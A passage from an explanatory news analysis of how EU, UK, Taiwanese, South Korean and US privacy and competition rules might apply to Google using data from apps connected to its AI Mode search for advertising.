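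Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Using an email to answer a question and using it to choose an ad are different purposes, so Google would probably have to ask about them separately. Accepting a pop-up that mentioned only better answers probably wouldn't count as consent to ads.

Two other rules would affect the design. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which is hard to reconcile with an inviting blue button for opting in and Shah's series of menus for opting out. If someone refuses, the Digital Markets Act also bars a gatekeeper from repeating the request for the same purpose more than once a year, so Google would have to be careful about showing such a pop-up again.

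These rules may partly explain why Germany, at least, still lacked AI Mode's app connections in late November, though Google hasn't given them as the reason. Google has announced no AI Mode ads for the EU, so data from connected apps probably doesn't affect ads in AI Mode answers there.

The United Kingdom may face the question sooner, because Schwartz lists it among the next countries to get the ads. It's unclear whether people there can connect their apps to AI Mode. British data protection law has a similar definition of consent and gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing. The UK has no direct equivalent of the EU's rule on combining data, but in October 2025 its competition regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose rules on how Google behaves.

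On 1 November, anoni.net found Hong Kong, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan on Google's list of places where people can connect apps to Search. Google had also just announced ads in AI Mode for ten countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, so people in those two countries may be among the first outside the United States to have both.

Taiwanese law emphasizes the right to refuse more than consent in advance. A company that uses personal data for marketing must stop if the person objects, and must offer a way to object the first time it markets to them. A plan that South Korea's data protection authority published in 2024 would let advertisers use data about online behaviour without consent as long as they couldn't identify anyone from it. anoni.net didn't establish how either would apply to summaries of a person's email. Both seem a poor fit, because neither addresses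 data that someone has agreed to share for a different purpose.

In the United States, where Google has offered both the feature and the ads for longest, the main legal risk is deception. In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices by quietly and retroactively changing its privacy policy. A 2011 FTC order, due to last twenty years, also forbids Google to misrepresent how it uses people's information or how much control they have over it. Google could point out that it published the exception and that users can disconnect their apps. But a regulator might be more interested in what Google told people who connected their apps before October, and in pages that continued to say "never used for ads".

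No regulator appears to have acted on the change. anoni.net found no public response from any data protection authority as of 1 November, only two weeks after the policy took effect. The closest precedent is from October 2023, when Germany's competition authority accepted commitments from Google to give people more choice over whether the company combines their data across services, including Gmail.
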